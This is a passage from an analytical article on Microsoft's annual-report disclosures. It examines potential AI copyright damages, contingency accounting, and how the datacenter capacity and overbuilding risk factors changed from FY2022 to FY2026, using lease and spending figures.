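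The potential damages depend heavily on how many works a court counts. US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the authors' 194 works, the maximum is only about $29 million, which is trivial for Microsoft, but a class action could cover far more books. The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to Rijo. Even the $750 minimum would bring the total to $8.1 billion, or about five weeks of Microsoft's FY2024 profit. Microsoft could owe far less, because a court may treat a collection of articles as a single work, and OpenAI could have to pay part of any award.

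### Why the accounts name none of these suits

The contingencies note in the FY2024 report, on pages 86 and 87, describes an Irish investigation into advertising on LinkedIn and 45 lawsuits, inherited when Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business, that claim cell phones cause brain tumors. The FY2026 note describes only the Irish matter. Neither note mentions an AI copyright suit or a reserve for one. In both, Microsoft groups all remaining claims under "other contingencies" and states that management does not expect them to have a material effect.

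Accounting and SEC rules may explain that omission. Accounting rules require a reserve only when a loss is both probable and estimable. Microsoft could argue that this test was not yet met, because no court had ruled on its fair use defense when it filed either report, and the *Times* had asked for "billions" without naming a figure. The SEC's rule on legal proceedings also lets a company leave out a suit for damages if the sum involved is no more than 10% of its current assets, such as cash and unpaid customer bills, which was about $16 billion for Microsoft in 2024.

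When a material loss is only reasonably possible, a company must estimate it or explain that it cannot. Microsoft disclosed on page 79 of its FY2026 report that it had set aside $553 million for all its legal matters and that further reasonably possible losses came to about $400 million. It did not break down either figure, so they might include AI claims. Together they come to less than two-thirds of what Anthropic paid. Microsoft may be confident of winning, or it may be unable to estimate what it would lose. The $400 million covers only losses it can estimate, so its actual losses could exceed the total.

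## What did it say about datacenter capacity, and was the warning new?

Most of the datacenter warning in the FY2024 report was a year old, unlike the copyright wording. The warning spans two risk factors on page 27, one about outages and the infrastructure needed to prevent them, and one about component shortages.

### How a shortage could hurt the company

Microsoft wrote that more traffic, more services and more complex products need more computing power, so it has to build, buy or lease datacenters and keep upgrading their equipment. It said those datacenters depend on "permitted and buildable land", predictable energy, networking supplies and servers, including graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs are the chips that companies use to train and run most large AI models.

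A surplus of one of these can't make up for a lack of another. Extra GPUs, for example, are useless without a building and a power connection. The scarcest item therefore limits how much computing Microsoft can sell, and which item is scarcest can change from year to year.

Microsoft named three things that could make these supplies more expensive or harder to get: the transition to clean energy, local and regional environmental rules, and geopolitical disruption. It didn't explain how, but it is easy to guess. If coal plants close faster than they are replaced, the grid may have less steady power. A county may refuse to let a datacenter use local water or run diesel generators. A conflict over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced AI chips. Microsoft itself wrote only that its servers and other hardware are assembled "in Asia and other geographies" where supply chains may fail.

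The report then listed possible failures, including lost customer data, outages, and too little power, water, storage or computing capacity. Any of these could make Microsoft's services worse, and customers might then leave or bring claims against the company.

That list combines outages with a lack of capacity, which cause different problems. An outage hurts existing customers and can lead to claims, because their contracts often promise that a service will be available nearly all the time. A lack of capacity mostly hurts Microsoft, which has to delay or turn away new business. The supply risk factor is mainly about capacity. In it, Microsoft warned that few companies make certain components, that some of them also supply its competitors, and that late deliveries could mean "reduced sales or inadequate datacenter capacity".

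### What changed between 2022 and 2024

| Part of the warning | FY2022 (pp. 29–30) | FY2023 (p. 30) | FY2024 (p. 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What datacenters depend on | Energy and networking supplies | Adds land, servers and GPUs | No change |
| What could disrupt supply | Clean energy transition, geopolitics | Adds local and regional environmental rules | No change |
| Possible failures | Lost data, poor connectivity, too little storage or computing capacity | Adds too little power | Adds outages and too little water |
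| Component shortages | Last in the supply factor | Last | First, with a mention of AI demand |

The sentence about land, energy and GPUs is the same in the FY2023 and FY2024 reports, except that the FY2023 version puts the abbreviation "GPUs" in brackets. The FY2022 report mentioned neither GPUs nor land in this passage. Within days of the 2023 filing, CNBC reported that Microsoft had warned of service disruptions if it could not get enough AI chips.

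The addition of "outages" in 2024 means little because the risk factor's heading already mentioned them. The new mention of water matters more, because many datacenters use water for cooling and this is a common reason for local people to object to a new one.

Microsoft also made real changes to the supply risk factor in 2024. It opened with the shortage of suppliers instead of defects in Xbox consoles and other devices, as it had in 2023. Microsoft also moved datacenter servers ahead of Xbox consoles in the list of hardware assembled in Asia, and wrote that it was looking for ways to add datacenter locations and servers, "particularly given the growing demand for AI services".

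Microsoft expanded its datacenter warning in 2024, but it had already warned about GPUs before then. The larger expansion came in 2023.

### The money behind the warning

Microsoft's spending and commitments changed far more in FY2024 than its wording did.

| Billions of dollars | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash spent on property and equipment | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Finance leases added during the year | 3.1 | 11.6 |
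| Construction commitments at year end | 13.5 | 35.4 |
| Purchase commitments at year end | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Future lease payments, including leases not yet begun | 79.8 | 172.7 |
| Leases signed but not yet begun (part of the row above) | about 42 | 117.0 |

The first row, taken from the cash flow statement Microsoft (2024) published with its results, shows a rise of 58%. That figure leaves out most of what Microsoft obtains by leasing. A finance lease gives the tenant most of the benefits of owning an asset, so the accounts treat it much like a purchase made with borrowed money.

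The last row shows leases that Microsoft had signed for space it could not yet use, so they did not yet count as debts on its balance sheet. In the notes to the FY2024 accounts, Microsoft reported $8.6 billion of operating leases and $108.4 billion of finance leases of this kind, mainly for datacenters. They were due to start between FY2025 and FY2030 and to run for up to 20 years. The total, $117.0 billion, was almost as much as the $118.5 billion in cash that Microsoft's operations generated that year.

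In the year before the July 2024 filing, Microsoft's construction commitments and future lease payments more than doubled, while its purchase commitments rose by only 6%. The increase was therefore mostly in commitments to buildings. In the risk section, Microsoft wrote that it spends "substantial amounts" on datacenters, but it gave the sums elsewhere, on pages 50 and 86.

### The shortage that already existed

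On the day Microsoft filed the report, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand for its AI services "remained higher than our available capacity", PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI as Demand Surges* reported. Management expected the constraints to last into the first half of FY2025, according to GuruFocus' *Microsoft Corp (MSFT) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript Highlights*. But in the report's risk section, Microsoft still said only that inadequate capacity "could" make its services worse.

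I don't think investors were misled.

Hood disclosed the shortage publicly within hours of the filing, whereas Alphabet's shareholders alleged that the company had kept its bug secret. The word "could" also applies to the harm, not the shortage, and the harm was hard to see. Azure was still growing quickly. Sales in the wider cloud segment were slightly below analysts' forecasts, but Hood blamed weak demand for non-AI services in parts of Europe, according to SiliconANGLE's *Strong Microsoft results dampened by slight miss on cloud sales*. Still, the annual report would have been more useful if it had mentioned the shortage.

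Management then repeatedly postponed the date when it expected supply to catch up.

| Earnings call | What management expected |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Constraints into the first half of FY2025 (July to December 2024) |
| January 2025 | Supply roughly in line with near-term demand by June 2025 |
| April 2025 | Some AI constraints after June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Constraints through December 2025 |
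| October 2025 | Constraints until at least June 2026 |

In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company was now short of power, and of finished buildings close to it, instead of chips. It had chips that it could not plug in. Bloomberg reported that October that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in some of its main US datacenter regions, including Northern Virginia. The restrictions meant the "reduced sales" that Microsoft had warned of, although its cloud business kept growing quickly.

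The shortage continued into the summer of 2026. In the FY2026 report, filed that July, Microsoft wrote about managing "infrastructure capacity constraints" and warned that they might lead it to change its prices or how it divides capacity among customers.

### The 2026 rewrite

Microsoft kept the central sentence about land, energy and GPUs in its FY2025 report, but reorganized the whole warning in its FY2026 report. The operational risks there (pages 22 and 23) begin with a new risk factor, headed "We may be unable to develop and expand adequate infrastructure". Outages, which came first in 2024, now come third, after supply problems.

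The new factor has separate passages on three obstacles to building:

- **Electricity.** Microsoft wrote that power grids in many regions face growing demand and limited capacity. It might have to wait for a connection or pay more for power, and alternative sources might not grow fast enough. In the central sentence, "predictable energy" became "predictable and affordable energy".
- **Local opposition.** Microsoft wrote that it faces "community opposition, state and local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent", and that opponents increasingly coordinate across jurisdictions. In 2024 the closest it came to this was the word "permitted" and a mention of local environmental rules.
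- **Skilled labor.** Datacenters need many engineers and construction workers. Shortages, disputes, rising wages or immigration restrictions could delay projects and raise their cost.

Microsoft also went from describing shortages as possible to reporting them. In 2024 it wrote that components might become unavailable, but in 2026 it wrote that critical components "are in short supply" and that it has experienced shortages of semiconductors, networking equipment, power systems and cooling equipment. It might have to pay above market rates or sign long-term contracts to get them. Paying more may not end the shortages quickly, because suppliers may need several years to expand.

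These admissions came at least two years after Hood began telling analysts about capacity constraints. Investors could learn sooner from the quarterly calls that Microsoft was short of capacity, though the FY2026 report gives a fuller account of the causes.

### The risk of building too much

Microsoft also acknowledged in 2024, though only in general terms, that it could build datacenters without enough customers to use them. The risks listed in its July results include investments that "may not achieve expected returns", and the 10-K warned that revenue might not keep up with infrastructure spending if too few people used its new products.

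On the July 2024 call, an analyst asked whether revenue from generative AI would justify the spending. Nadella answered that Microsoft spends in response to demand, as GuruFocus summarized, and that much of the money goes into long-term assets such as datacenters. That answer works better for servers than for buildings, because Microsoft can order servers fairly close to when it needs them and can buy fewer if sales slow. It has to commit to a building years ahead, and then pay for it whether or not anyone uses it. Of the $172.7 billion in lease payments it owed in June 2024, $160.5 billion fell due after FY2025.

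Demand has proved difficult to forecast. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled some datacenter leases, which they took as a sign that it might have more space than it needed. By October, Hood was telling investors that Microsoft had not caught up with demand as she had expected.

In the FY2026 report (pages 15 and 16), Microsoft discussed overbuilding much more directly. It wrote that it was investing "in advance of fully developed revenue streams" and that demand was hard to forecast. If it overestimated demand, it might have underused infrastructure and need to record an impairment, which means lowering the assets' value in its accounts and deducting the loss from its profit. It also warned that higher interest rates or a lower credit rating could make the spending harder to finance.

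Microsoft added that large customers, including partners that also compete with it, might move their AI work elsewhere. It did not name OpenAI in that passage, but OpenAI is the obvious example. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. Much of the demand depends on one customer's ability to pay, so a shortage of capacity today is weak evidence that Microsoft will fill its datacenters in 2030.

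Microsoft's commitments under leases it had signed but not yet begun fell from $117.0 billion in June 2024 to $92.7 billion a year later, as many of the leases started. By June 2026 they had reached $329.1 billion, according to BTW Media. Most of these leases are for datacenters, and they start between FY2027 and FY2033. Some still depend on contractual conditions, so Microsoft may not owe the full amount. An impairment would not capture all of this exposure, because leases that have not begun are not yet assets that Microsoft can write down.
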